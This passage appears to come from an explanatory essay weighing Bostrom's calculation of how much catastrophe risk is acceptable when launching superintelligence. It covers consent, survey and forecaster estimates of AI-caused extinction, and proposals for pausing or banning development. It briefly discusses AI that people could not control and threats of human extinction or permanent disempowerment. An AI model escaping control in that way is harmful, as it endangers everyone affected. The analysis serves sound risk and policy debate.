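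Bostrom has replied that he doesn't endorse the restricted view as a complete ethics. He thinks it useful to work out one part of a complicated question at a time, and points out that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on distant descendants. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any. In the basic model, with an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up just a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations would wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%.

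Giving the future more weight can raise the maximum acceptable risk instead of lowering it. In Jones's model, it raises that maximum above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation also lives longer.

The figure of 1,400 years assumes very large gains, including treatments for ageing that nobody could fully test for decades. Making those gains less likely lowers the limit less than one might expect. If a working system had only a 10% chance of delivering 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the limit would still be 77%. With a 1% chance, it would be 25%. The average depends mostly on the very large gain, so the calculation is only as reliable as the reasons for believing a gain of that size is possible.

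The averaging has another odd consequence. Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that killed 97% of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years would then narrowly pass, because the average would be 42 years, which is more than 40. The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome, although a failed launch could leave people alive under a permanent tyranny.

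**Medicine without superintelligence.** Narrow systems such as AlphaFold may lengthen lives at far less risk. If they doubled remaining life expectancy without superintelligence (L0) to 80 years, the break-even limit would fall only from 97% to 94%, but the best wait would grow much more. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, it would rise from eight months to more than six years. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a delay of as much as 50 years, but he treats it as a special case. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely it is. He replies that progress on ageing has been slow so far.

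A heart patient can consent to an operation or refuse it, but a few companies or governments would make the decision about superintelligence for everyone, including people who would refuse. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He suspects that most people, if asked whether they would accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life, would find the question absurd.

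Bostrom argues that concern for family can favor either waiting or hurrying, since the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want to hurry for their parents'. That is a fair answer about family, but it doesn't address consent. Better estimates could settle how many years the gamble would gain on average, but they couldn't show that anyone has the right to take it on behalf of people who object.

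### Where the probabilities come from

Published estimates of the chance that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe are judgements, because no superintelligence exists to measure and no tested theory predicts the risk. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. MIRI's leaders put it above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

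In Grace's 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10% for a narrower question, about this happening because people couldn't control AI, although a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but that doesn't show which estimate of extinction risk is right.

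These numbers also measure a different risk from the one used in the sum. A forecaster who says 5% is averaging over futures in which people build superintelligence carelessly, build it carefully or never build it. The sum uses the chance of catastrophe if somebody launches a particular system at a particular time, which could be much higher or lower. Bostrom and Jones don't claim to know that chance. Bostrom tries values from 1% to 99%, and Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up".

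How much this matters depends on the limit. A limit of 97% is above nearly every published estimate, so someone who accepts the 1,400 years and counts only the living has little reason to argue about the probability. Jones's limit of 4.9% is above the tournament's medians but below Hinton's figure and both of the survey's medians, so whether the gamble is acceptable depends on which estimate is used. The lower survey median is 5%, and the estimates are too rough for a difference of 0.1 percentage points to settle the question.

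### From prohibition to full speed

The strictest public positions set conditions instead of a numerical limit. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Meeting the first condition would lower p, and meeting the second would provide the consent that Bostrom's calculation leaves out. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

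Even supporters of a ban may not want it to be permanent. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen want an international deal to spread its development over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Amodei became more supportive of slowing AI progress during 2026. Häggström read his January essay as an argument for racing ahead, but in September Amodei called for slowing progress by a year or two. His peers at other companies had begun to say similar things. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns become common until companies share safety standards.

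Bostrom's calculation gives a rough test of such delays. Suppose the risk today is 20% and success would bring 1,400 years of life. A two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below 16% using the model's death rate, or below 19% using the actual one. A ten-year delay could never be worthwhile with the model's death rate, even if it removed the risk entirely, but with the actual rate it is worthwhile if the risk falls below about 14%. So even for people who care only about those now alive, a year or two is easy to justify if it produces real safety work, and a decade is defensible.

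The position of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is less clear. After the Riemann proof he wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the next year's choices would matter greatly. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improved itself without limits, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes his later comment that "this path is not inevitable". He also pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's call for AI companies to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improving AI. Doing so would slow the most dangerous work without stopping it. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier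 models immediately while governments negotiate an agreement with China.

Some people reject slowing AI development because they don't believe superintelligence is coming. In their view, a pause would give up ordinary benefits to prevent an imaginary danger. Others fear that a pause would backfire. Bostrom says, for example, that it could drive the work into secret or military projects, let computing power build up until progress resumes explosively, or become a permanent ban.

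In the United States, the most common argument against pausing is that China would build superhuman AI first. This has some force, because a pause reduces the risk only if a more careless developer doesn't use the time to catch up. Suppose a careful developer could halve its risk from 20% to 10% by waiting, but waiting gave a rival with a 30% risk an even chance of launching first. The average risk would still be 20%.

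The same example supports an agreement, since the careful developer would get the full reduction if the rival waited too. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about existential risk. Bostrom thinks that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and have inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.
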